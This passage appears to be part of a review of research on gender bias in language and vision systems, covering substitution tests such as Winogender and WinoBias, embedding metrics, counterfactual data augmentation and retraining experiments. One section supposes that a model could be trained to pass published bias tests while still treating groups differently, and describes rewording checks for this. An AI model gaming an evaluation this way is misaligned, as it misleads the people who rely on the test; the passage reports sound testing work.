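In each round, people label some of the new examples and the model labels the rest. The error δ is the most that a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data. If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the bias can change by at most five times δ. The imSitu model started with an error of 20 points, which would allow a change of 100 points, so the limit is useless there. Retraining amplified bias much less for an accurate classifier that started with a small error. In a test where half the images showed dogs, the predicted share of dogs rose by only 0.8 points under the same 80% condition.

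Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, extended this question to text by repeatedly training a small language model on biographies it had written. They summarized the differences in true positive rates between women and men in a single gap score, and a higher score means less equal rates. After training on biographies written by people, the model had a gap score of 13.18. One round of training on its own biographies raised this to 15.84, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, from 42.14 to 41.97. By the fourth round, the gap score had reached 20.37, but the knowledge score had dropped to 33.82.

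The early rise supports the team's warning that bias can grow before ordinary tests reveal a problem. The later figures are harder to interpret because the model was deteriorating in other ways. In that experiment, each generated biography began with 30 tokens from a real one. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45 by the fifth, as its accuracy at identifying occupations dropped from 80% to 72%.

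## Tests that swap genders and names, from 2018

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap in accuracy between women and men in biography classifiers, but such a gap does not show that a system reacts to gender itself. They came closer to showing this when they edited names and gender words and some of the predictions changed. A substitution test like this changes only a name or gender word in an input and checks whether the output changes. In 2018, several teams published standard sets of sentences for such tests.

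### Why embedding scores were not enough

Many researchers had measured bias in word embeddings because they expected it to carry over into the systems built on them. But a system may not use an association in its embeddings, or may learn a different one from its labelled training examples. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no research that confirmed the expectation, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

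The researchers trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then increased or reduced their bias. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, taking out sentences that either fit stereotypes or went against them. The other moved the finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they computed the WEAT effect size, built a complete system on the vectors and measured how much its accuracy differed between groups. Some systems worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

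Systems with higher WEAT scores did not reliably have larger gaps in behaviour. The pronoun systems that used word2vec showed a moderate relationship between the two, but those that used fastText did not. The English hate-speech detectors showed no overall relationship, and the Spanish ones showed no positive relationship for gender under any condition. The choice of embedding method could also reverse a gap. With unmodified fastText vectors, the English detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for attacks on men than for attacks on women, but with unmodified word2vec vectors it was 4 points lower.

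Part of the mismatch arose because the two measurements used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with association tests built from the same words as the system tests. The correlations were then moderate to high for pronouns, but still low or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation between internal and behavioural measures in a language model, but it disappeared when the researchers computed the measures on different data sets.

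Internal scores can therefore predict behaviour in some closely matched cases, but they can't replace a test of the system. In the 2024 study, a pronoun system that used an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026) treats internal-state bias and behavioural bias as separate subjects.

### The logic of a substitution test

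In a substitution test, the tester writes two inputs that are identical except for a name or gendered word, runs the system on both and compares the outputs. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, the changed word must have caused any difference. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, but does have to assume that gender should not affect it. That assumption is reasonable for a program that detects angry complaints, but not for every medical question.

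Two numbers summarize the results for n pairs:

average difference = (1 / n) × Σ [output for the woman's version − output for the man's version]

share changed = (number of pairs with different decisions) / n

Suppose a customer service program scores each complaint for anger from 0 to 1 and marks it as urgent if it scores at least 0.60. A tester submits each of five complaints twice, signed once by Mary and once by John, and gets these hypothetical results.

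| Complaint | Mary | John | Difference | Urgent for Mary? | Urgent for John? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.04 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.07 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.05 | no | no |

The average difference is zero, and the program marks two complaints as urgent for each name. But the name changes two of the five decisions, or 40%. Conversely, if John's score were 0.04 higher than Mary's for every complaint, the program would consistently favour John, but only the first decision would change.

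Chat models may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to run each version several times and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

Neither number measures bias amplification. A substitution test compares a system's outputs for two versions of the same input, so it can show that the system reacts to gender, but not whether the reaction is stronger than the associations in its training data.

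### From job applications to software

Economists and sociologists had tested employers in a similar way for decades. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) built on British studies dating back to 1970. Its invented résumés avoided two problems that arose when other researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews. The two actors always differed in more than race, and they knew the purpose of the study.

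Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four résumés to each employer, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each kind an African-American-sounding name. They found distinctive names in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but didn't sound African-American to many people.

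Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. They treated the two groups equally in 88% of cases, mostly because they called nobody back. They favoured the white-sounding names in 8.4% of cases and the African-American-sounding names in 3.5%. In sales jobs, women received slightly more callbacks than men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

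A single employer's choice in this experiment reveals little about the effect of names, because the four résumés also differed in other ways. They had to differ, since an employer would notice the same résumé under two names. Measuring the effect therefore required randomly assigning names across thousands of applications. A program that keeps no memory of earlier inputs can receive the same text twice with only the name changed, so each pair by itself shows the name's effect.

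The approach also inherits a weakness, because Bertrand and Mullainathan varied names, which signal more than race.

### Winogender

In April 2018, two teams independently published tests of coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of sentences built from two templates for each of 60 occupations. In one of the paramedic templates, the paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. The other ends "even though she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" should not change either answer.

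The team also wrote a version of each template with "someone" in place of the second person, which brought the total to 720 sentences. Ten crowd workers judged each sentence, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended ones. The team then tested three publicly available systems.

| Type of system | Pairs with different answers for "he" and "she" | "He" matched to the occupation | "She" matched to the occupation | "They" matched to the occupation |
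|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 68% | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural network | 13% | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The neural network looks the least biased, but its answers had little room to change because it chose the occupation for 87% of male pronouns and 80% of female ones. The occupation is the correct answer in only half of the sentences, so a system that always chose it would have no gender gap and still be wrong half the time. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the test can demonstrate bias but can't prove its absence.

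The neural network also made more errors when the correct answer went against an occupation's majority gender. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 36.7% for female pronouns and from 49.2% to 46.7% for male pronouns.

The team used the word "manager" to illustrate how a skew can grow in stages:

- In US labour statistics, 38.5% of managers were women.
- In a large collection of web news, 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female. This figure comes from an automatically compiled list of nouns that many pronoun systems used, including these three.
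- In the test, none of the three systems matched a female pronoun to a manager.

The paper presents this as amplification along a chain of programs, partly because a system has to choose one person for each pronoun. But about 33 of the 38.5 points of the fall lie between the workforce and the news text, and the systems account for only the last 5. The zero is also weak evidence by itself, because each system was tested on only four sentences with a manager and a female pronoun, and the manager was the correct answer in two of them.

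Across all occupations, the systems' preferences for "she" or "he" correlated with women's share of mentions in the news text at 0.87 for the rule-based system, 0.46 for the statistical one and 0.35 for the neural network. The correlations with labour statistics were lower, at 0.55, 0.31 and 0.31. This suggests that the systems' preferences, especially those of the rule-based one, reflected their text sources more closely than the workforce.

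### WinoBias

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents the other test, WinoBias. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions two people by occupation, from a list of 40 occupations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". Here "she" must be the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes will choose the nurse.

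Some of the sentences require this kind of knowledge about the world, while the others require only grammar. For each type of sentence, the team compared accuracy when the correct occupation matched the stereotype for the pronoun's gender with accuracy when it did not. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine two measures of accuracy into a number from 0 to 100.

| Type of system | Knowledge, fits stereotype | Knowledge, goes against it | Grammar, fits stereotype | Grammar, goes against it |
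|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural network | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The average gap was 21.1 points. The gap appeared even where grammar determined the answer, so the systems sometimes relied on gender when they had a better clue.

These gaps do not measure how often gender causes errors in ordinary documents. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a standard collection of news and other texts, the neural network's score fell from 66.4 to 65.9, and the statistical system's from 61.3 to 60.3. The WinoBias sentences were written to leave out most of the clues that longer texts offer. The team also reduced the WinoBias gaps by retraining two of the systems with gender-swapped copies of their training text.

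WinoBias classes an occupation as stereotypically male or female by which gender holds more than half of its jobs. This works well for carpenters (2% women) and secretaries (95% women). But it also classes editors, at 52% women, as stereotypically female and salespeople, at 48%, as stereotypically male. Few people would find a male editor surprising, so the average gap may understate the effect of strong stereotypes.

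### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested programs that estimate the emotion in a text. Their Equity Evaluation Corpus contains 8,640 short sentences built from 11 templates. One sentence is "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and its match replaces "my mom" with "my dad". Other sentences use 40 first names, ten each for African-American women, African-American men, European-American women and European-American men.

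The researchers had an unusually large number of systems to test because they helped run a contest in which 50 teams submitted 219 systems. Each system rated tweets from 0 to 1 on either the strength of one emotion or how positive they were. The contestants also had to run their systems on a second set of sentences. They learned its purpose only after the contest, so they couldn't prepare for the bias test.

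Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for each system. They compared the scores for phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad" directly, but averaged the scores for the names in each group so that no single name could determine the result.

| Rating | No significant difference | Higher for women | Higher for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 |
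| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Positive feeling | 5 | 22 | 9 |

Of the 219 systems, 167 (76%) consistently gave higher scores to one gender, and 186 gave significantly different scores to African-American and European-American names. Most gave the African-American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy.

The differences were usually small. In the systems with a significant gender gap, they averaged 0.03 or less, although a single pair could differ by as much as 0.34. With 1,584 pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant if consistent. On the 44 pairs without emotion words, only 29 systems had a significant gender gap, even though the average differences were about the same size or larger.

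The systems without a significant gap could still be more sensitive to gender than the others. For anger, their scores differed by about 0.04 within a pair, compared with 0.02 or less in the other systems, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as in the example with Mary and John. Most of the systems without a significant gap also performed poorly in the contest itself.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not determine where the biases came from. They also tested a simple program that learned only from the words in the contest's training tweets, and it gave higher anger scores to sentences about men and sentences with European-American names. Most of the systems with a significant gap instead gave higher anger scores to sentences about women and sentences with African-American names, so the training tweets alone don't explain the common pattern. Many teams had also used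 word embeddings, emotion dictionaries or other outside resources, which may have introduced their own associations.

### Newer models on similar sentences

The 2018 scores are little guide to current products, because language models have since overtaken the systems tested. Later studies have reused the test sentences for other purposes. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) used WinoBias and Winogender to check how well open models' confidence matched their accuracy for each pronoun. On WinoBias, Google's Gemma-2-9B, released in 2024, had the worst match and leaned strongly towards male pronouns. GPT-J-6B, from 2021, was among the best, so newer models are not always better on this measure.

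Leading models still associate gender with stereotypes when they have to supply the gender themselves. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten recent models on 40 phrases that fit stereotypes of women or men. Four of the models assigned a phrase to the opposite gender at these rates.

| Model | Feminine phrases assigned to men | Masculine phrases assigned to women |
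|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% |

Five of the ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, had no significant difference between the two rates. Three assigned feminine phrases to men more often than the reverse, and two did the opposite, so most models no longer share one direction.

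But equal rates do not mean that a model ignores stereotypes. A model that always followed the stereotype would also have equal rates, both zero. A model that ignored stereotypes but had to choose a gender would have rates near 50%, and both of GPT-5.5's rates were far below that.

### Sensitivity to wording

A substitution test that measures a stable property of a system should give the same result after small changes in wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) checked this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* with RoBERTa, a language model they trained for several tasks. For example, they changed "The situation makes her feel angry" to "She is feeling angry due to the situation".

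They wrote 40 new versions of seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and 13 of these led to a different conclusion from the original. In nine, a significant difference disappeared, in three, one appeared, and in one, the difference reversed direction. But sentences about men still scored as significantly more positive in 28 of the 40 versions, while sentences about women did so in only one.

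Results on other tasks were much less stable. When the model filled in missing words, it associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women in sentences of the form "she is kind". Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, while "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. In a task that tested whether one sentence follows from another, switching from the active to the passive voice reversed the gender gap.

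Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that harmlessly paraphrasing Winogender's sentences, or using a different random sample of them, changed the models' bias scores and ranking.

This instability is a strong reason to distrust a score from one template, but not to abandon substitution tests. A difference within one pair is still a real effect of the changed word, though the effect may differ in other sentences. Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates, or carefully handwritten test sentences where these exist. Testers can then report both the average result and how much it varies between wordings.

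### Flawed pairs

Tests written carefully by hand have their own problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined Winogender, WinoBias and two larger sets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in which crowd workers wrote about stereotypes of many groups. They listed possible flaws and estimated how many pairs had none. They also estimated how many had either no flaws or only basic errors, such as bad grammar or an ambiguous answer.

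| Test set | No flaws | No flaws except basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |
| WinoBias, grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

Proofreading would therefore not fix most of the flawed pairs. One pair in CrowS-Pairs compares a Scottish horse with an American one, which has nothing to do with prejudice against people. Another compares "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", so a tester can't tell whether race, gender or personality caused a difference. In one WinoBias sentence, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. This mixes a stereotype about labourers with one about physical strength.

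The flaws matter less when only a pronoun changes. A misspelled word in a WinoBias sentence appears in both the "he" and the "she" version, so it can't by itself explain why the answers differ. An ambiguous answer is more serious, because WinoBias scores depend on which answer counts as correct. The high agreement among Winogender's crowd workers shows that people understood the sentences, but Blodgett and colleagues also asked whether each pair measured a meaningful stereotype. For example, they object that "homeowner", which Winogender uses as a neutral second person, has its own gender association.

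### Public test sentences

The sentences in these test sets have been online for years. A newer model's training data may include them, or its developers may have trained it to do well on them. In either case, the model could pass the published tests and still treat women and men differently in other sentences.

Testers can check whether a model has been trained to pass a published test by rewording the questions. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) did this in a study of geographic bias, in which models rated places on qualities such as how intelligent their residents are. One model, GPT-6 Luna, had a bias score near zero because it rated almost every place about 5 out of 10. The researchers suspected that a model trained to pass a published test would look unbiased only under the original wording, so they tried four other wordings on 500 places. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor the other model they checked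 showed less bias specifically under the original wording. The study did not test gender, but the same check would work for Winogender or WinoBias.

One reworded version is not enough to show that a model has memorized a test, because harmless changes in wording can also shift the scores of a model that has never seen the test. If a model does well on the published sentences but consistently worse on many different rewordings, that would be evidence of memorization. New sentences that the testers keep private are safer.

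### People left out of a two-way swap

The Equity Evaluation Corpus compares only women with men. Winogender includes "they", but its main analysis of bias covers only "he" and "she". This omission matters because the 2018 systems did worst with "they", often matching it to neither person. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the systems may have read it as plural.

*WinoPron* (2024) revises the Winogender sentences to cover more pronouns. It also separates grammatical forms that the original treated as equivalent, such as "she" and "her". Models had more trouble with less common pronouns and with object forms such as "her" and "him".

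Adding a third or fourth version to a substitution test is easy, but the results are harder to interpret. A model may fail to match a rare pronoun to a surgeon because it associates surgeons with men, or because it can't handle that pronoun in any sentence. The revised test therefore separately measures whether a model can do the task and whether it wrongly favours one person for a particular pronoun.

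## Experiments that change the training data, from 2018

From 2018, researchers tested directly whether training data caused a model's bias by changing the data, retraining the model and checking whether the bias changed too. A substitution test can show that a system reacts to gender, but not where it learned to do so. A correlation between a corpus and a model is stronger evidence of the source, but it can't prove that one caused the other.

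### Counterfactual data augmentation

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example with the gender words swapped. For the sentence "her teacher was proud of her", it works as follows:

1. The program looks up each word in a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". Here it finds only "her", twice.
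2. It decides what each "her" should become. The first is possessive, so it becomes "his", and the second is an object, so it becomes "him". The program needs grammatical labels for this, because a single fixed replacement would produce "him teacher" or "proud of his".
3. It checks whether the word refers to a named person. If so, it leaves the word alone, to avoid sentences about a king called Elizabeth.
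4. It adds "his teacher was proud of him" to the corpus and keeps the original. If the original has a label, such as the correct answer to a task, the copy gets the same one.

Swapping masculine pronouns for feminine ones has a similar problem, since "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

In languages with grammatical gender, changing a noun's gender means changing the words that agree with it. The Spanish "el profesor cansado" (the tired teacher) becomes "la profesora cansada", with a new article and a new adjective ending. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) presents a method for such languages, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes in four steps. The program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, identifies the words that must agree with it, and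 rewrites them to match. In tests on four languages, the method reduced stereotyping and kept the sentences grammatical.

The basic method became popular because it is simple, according to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Researchers are still refining it, for example in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

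Lu and colleagues tested the method on two systems that match pronouns to people and on a small language model. For the pronoun systems, they used sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and measured how strongly each system linked the occupation with "he" and then with "she". For the language model, they compared the log-probability of an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". The surplus of male pronouns in the corpus does not affect this comparison, because the pronoun is already given. In both cases,

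bias = average over occupations of |average difference between the "he" and "she" versions|

| System | Bias, original data | Bias, swapped copies added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pronoun system | 3.00 | 1.03 | −66% |
| Second pronoun system | 2.95 | 0.93 | −68% |
| Language model | 0.054 | 0.029 | −46% |
| Language model, every listed word swapped without checks | 0.054 | 0.008 | −85% |

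Accuracy hardly changed. The language model's original bias of 0.054 means that an occupation was typically about 5.5% more likely after a mention of one gender than after a mention of the other.

This is good evidence that the data caused the bias, because the systems in each comparison differed only in their training data. But the test used the same list of gender words as the swapping. Lu and colleagues expected swapping without checks to remove nearly all the bias on such a test, so the 85% reduction may not carry over to gender cues missing from the list. The smaller reduction in the row above suggests that sentences about named people, which the checks exclude from swapping, contributed much of the bias.

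### Swapping names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, tried to close that gap. They imagine a text about Tom that continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". Since "he" refers to Tom, the copy added to the corpus keeps the pronoun, and the enlarged corpus links "he" with "executive" twice. They argue that this strengthens the association, but the rest of the corpus doubles too, so the association probably stays about the same.

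To solve this, they also swapped first names. They took the 2,500 most common names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired each with a fixed name of the other gender. The names in a pair had to be similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. If the common name "James" became the rare name "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts taken from men and become a new marker for them. If "John" and "Taylor" were paired, a man called Taylor would become John and the text would still be about a man. An algorithm chose the pairs that gave the closest match overall.

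They also tried replacing text instead of copying it, swapping each document with a probability of 50%. This keeps the corpus the same size and avoids the unusual statistics of a duplicated corpus, in which nearly every word count is even.

The team trained word2vec vectors on news text and on Wikipedia, then repeated the clustering test that Gonen and Goldberg used to find gender groupings. Swapping names and replacing the original text reduced the match between clusters and gender by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia, more than any method that left names alone. But a classifier could still recover the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia vectors. One reason may be that swapping, like removing the gender direction, leaves related words close together, since "football" still appears near "quarterback" in the text.

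Changing the data also preserved legitimate gender information better than removing the gender direction after training. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the untreated news vectors had an error rate of 9.3%. Removing the gender direction raised the error rate to at least 27.1%, while the data-swapping methods lowered it.

All these methods depend on the word list. The list that Lu and colleagues used pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word. Words such as "breastfeed" have no counterpart to swap in. The pairs also leave out people who are neither women nor men.

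### Tracing bias to documents

Swapping treats every document alike. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, instead estimated how much each document contributes to an embedding's bias:

contribution of a document = bias with the full corpus − bias after training without that document

Training a new embedding for each of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of removing each article. GloVe learns from a table of how often words appear near each other. The researchers subtracted each article's counts from this table and estimated how far that would move the vectors of the words in an association test, which compared science and arts words with men's and women's words. They then recalculated the test's effect size from the moved vectors.

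To check the estimates, they removed groups of articles and trained new embeddings. The predicted effect sizes closely matched the actual ones, with an r² of 0.995 (1 is a perfect fit). Removing the 1,000 articles that most increased the bias, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the direction of the effect. Removing 10,000 such articles lowered the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though they had chosen the articles for their influence on GloVe. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

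Most of the influential articles affected the bias in intuitive ways. Obituaries of male astronomers increased it, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, which fits the explanation that embeddings also learn from shared neighbours.

The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because many of these articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way. The test averages over only eight words per list, so one or two such words can change the result a lot. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their experiment shows that the text determines the score, but not that 0.07% of the articles contain most of the newspaper's gender bias.

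### Changing pronouns during language-model training

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated only the end of training. They had saved copies of the models throughout training and knew the exact order of the text. For four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

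They adapted WinoBias into a multiple-choice test. Given a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, the model chose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical choices, with 0.5 meaning no bias. The score fell for every model, and the largest model's score dropped from above 0.5 to below it. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, the set of stereotype sentences, also improved, with little loss on a general language test.

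The pronouns in the late training data therefore affected the models' behaviour. But the pronouns were replaced in only one direction, so the experiment doesn't show what balanced text would do. A model that always chose "her" would score about 0.5 if half the correct answers were "her", so a score near 0.5 could reflect a general preference for that pronoun. Such a preference can't explain why the largest model fell below 0.5, which suggests that some associations with particular occupations also changed.

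Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Rewriting History*. They experimented on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations for which a model had shown bias. In one version, they made all the male pronouns female for stereotypically male occupations, and in another they made the female pronouns male for stereotypically female ones. In their version of WinoBias, the model had to choose which of two occupations a pronoun referred to, so a general preference for "she" could not produce the right answer.

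The accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences narrowed in both models and both versions. These changes came near the start of training, so the result supports the Pythia finding at a different stage. Nadkarni and colleagues trained each version three times because they found that repeating identical training could give different results, which they attribute to running it across many processors. They don't claim that the pronouns were the only cause of the bias.

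### Balanced images

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that amplification can persist even when every label appears equally often with women and men. They used the COCO and imSitu images from the 2017 amplification study, but their models named only the objects or activity. The 2017 formula also needs gender predictions, so they instead measured leakage, which is how accurately a second program can guess the person's gender from the labels alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

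A model's mistakes also affect leakage, so the team added random errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions. Then

amplification = leakage from the model − leakage from the true labels with random errors

| Images | Leakage from labels with errors | Leakage from model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
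| imSitu, all | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

Balancing made the true labels almost useless for guessing gender, but hardly reduced the leakage from the imSitu model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will label too many women as cooking.

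Two features of the experiment probably inflate the figures for the balanced images. The program that predicted gender from the true labels received only whether each label was present, while the one that predicted it from the model's output received numerical scores, which contain more information. Some leakage could therefore remain even if the model's final labels were balanced. The team also balanced the data by discarding images, which left 6,156 of the 22,826 COCO training images. The models became less accurate, and Hall and colleagues later found that, beyond a certain point, more training data reduces amplification. Training on a random sample of the same size would have separated the effect of balancing from that of having less data.

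The team had more success by changing how the models learned. They added a second network that predicted gender from the model's internal features, and trained the model to make that prediction harder. Amplification fell to 4.57 for COCO and 6.63 for imSitu, while accuracy dropped by about one or two points. On the balanced images, the same technique reduced amplification further, to 2.51 and 4.64, so balancing still helped when combined with this method.

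### Fine-tuning on debiased text

Most developers can't retrain a language model from scratch, but they can fine-tune one by training it further on new text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested whether debiased text helps during fine-tuning. They started with a 50-million-token collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles, in which 72% of the gender words were male. They removed 13,452 sentences with strong stereotypes, then changed male words to female ones in other sentences.

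The researchers compared a basic swapping program with a more careful one, which used a language model to choose natural replacements and reject false or ungrammatical sentences. A reviewer who checked samples approved 40% of the basic program's decisions and 77% of the careful one's. The careful program brought the gender split to 58% and 42%.

Even an equal split would not remove every association, because it corrects representation imbalance but not association imbalance. In the invented corpus from the first section, replacing a third of the "he" contexts with "she" makes the pronouns equally common, but "engineer" still leans male and "nurse" still leans female. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the whole corpus removes both imbalances.

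| | All contexts, she / he | "Nurse", she / he | "Engineer", she / he |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 / 3,000 | 60 / 90 | 10 / 120 |
| A third of "he" replaced | 2,000 / 2,000 | 90 / 60 | 50 / 80 |
| Swapped copy added | 4,000 / 4,000 | 150 / 150 | 130 / 130 |

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on debiased text often looked less biased than the originals. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, both Llama models moved closer to the ideal score. But much of the apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers used models fine-tuned on the unchanged text as the baseline, which many earlier studies had not done. On the RedditBias test, where 0 is best, the largest model scored −1.16 after training on unchanged text and −1.41 after training on text from the basic swapping program.

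They also wrote a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" for 20 occupations, 100 times each. The debiased text had a clearer effect on this test. After training on the careful program's output, the models showed less male bias for stereotypically male occupations but leaned too far towards women for stereotypically female ones, as one would expect from replacing male words with female ones across the corpus.

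### Explanations for the mixed results

Words or objects that stand in for gender explain the image results better than the text results. Wang and colleagues could choose which images to keep, but they couldn't change a person's gender without changing the rest of the picture. When they blacked out the people in the COCO images, amplification fell only from 9.93 to 5.29, so the surroundings also contained clues to gender. Counterfactual data augmentation partly avoids this problem because it copies the surroundings too. If "softball" appears near "she", the copy puts it near "he", so "softball" no longer predicts either pronoun. The word can still predict names and other gender cues that the program doesn't swap.

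Another possibility is that models acquire their biases early and later data can't change them. The Pythia experiment is evidence against a strong version of this explanation, because changing the last 7% of training was enough to alter the models' answers. Lu and colleagues found that training data restored gender bias in one pronoun system after they had removed the gender direction from its initial word vectors. Fine-tuning may also involve too little text. Görge and colleagues trained ten times on a subset of 50 million tokens, for at most 500 million tokens in total, while the Pythia models were trained on 21 billion tokens of altered text. Görge and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

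Poor benchmarks explain part of the 2025 results. Training on ordinary text, without any debiasing, improved some bias scores, so those scores depend on something besides the gender balance of the data. The sentence-completion test detected changes that the standard benchmarks largely missed, including the overcorrection for stereotypically female occupations. The retraining experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 used narrower tests that more closely matched the changes to the data, and compared each altered model with one trained on the original text.

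## Language models compared with their training text, from 2019

The retraining experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 show that changing the training text changes the model, but not whether an ordinary model's gender associations are stronger than those in its training text. To find out, researchers have to count gender words in both the training corpus and the model's output, but most developers keep their corpora private. Early studies therefore compared generated text with labour statistics, or compared generated text about women with generated text about men.

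### Tests without the corpus

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, gave language models the start of a sentence, such as "The woman worked as", and studied how the models continued it. They also introduced regard, a measure of how favourably a text presents someone's social position. Regard differs from sentiment because a cheerful sentence can still put a person in a lowly role. A prompt that states the gender can't show which gender a model would have supplied, so later studies often left gender out of the prompt.

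In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun that could refer to either. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. Otherwise, they were 6.8 times as likely to choose a stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times as likely to choose a stereotypically male one when it was male. Always giving the most likely answer exaggerates a preference, so these ratios don't measure the strength of the underlying association.

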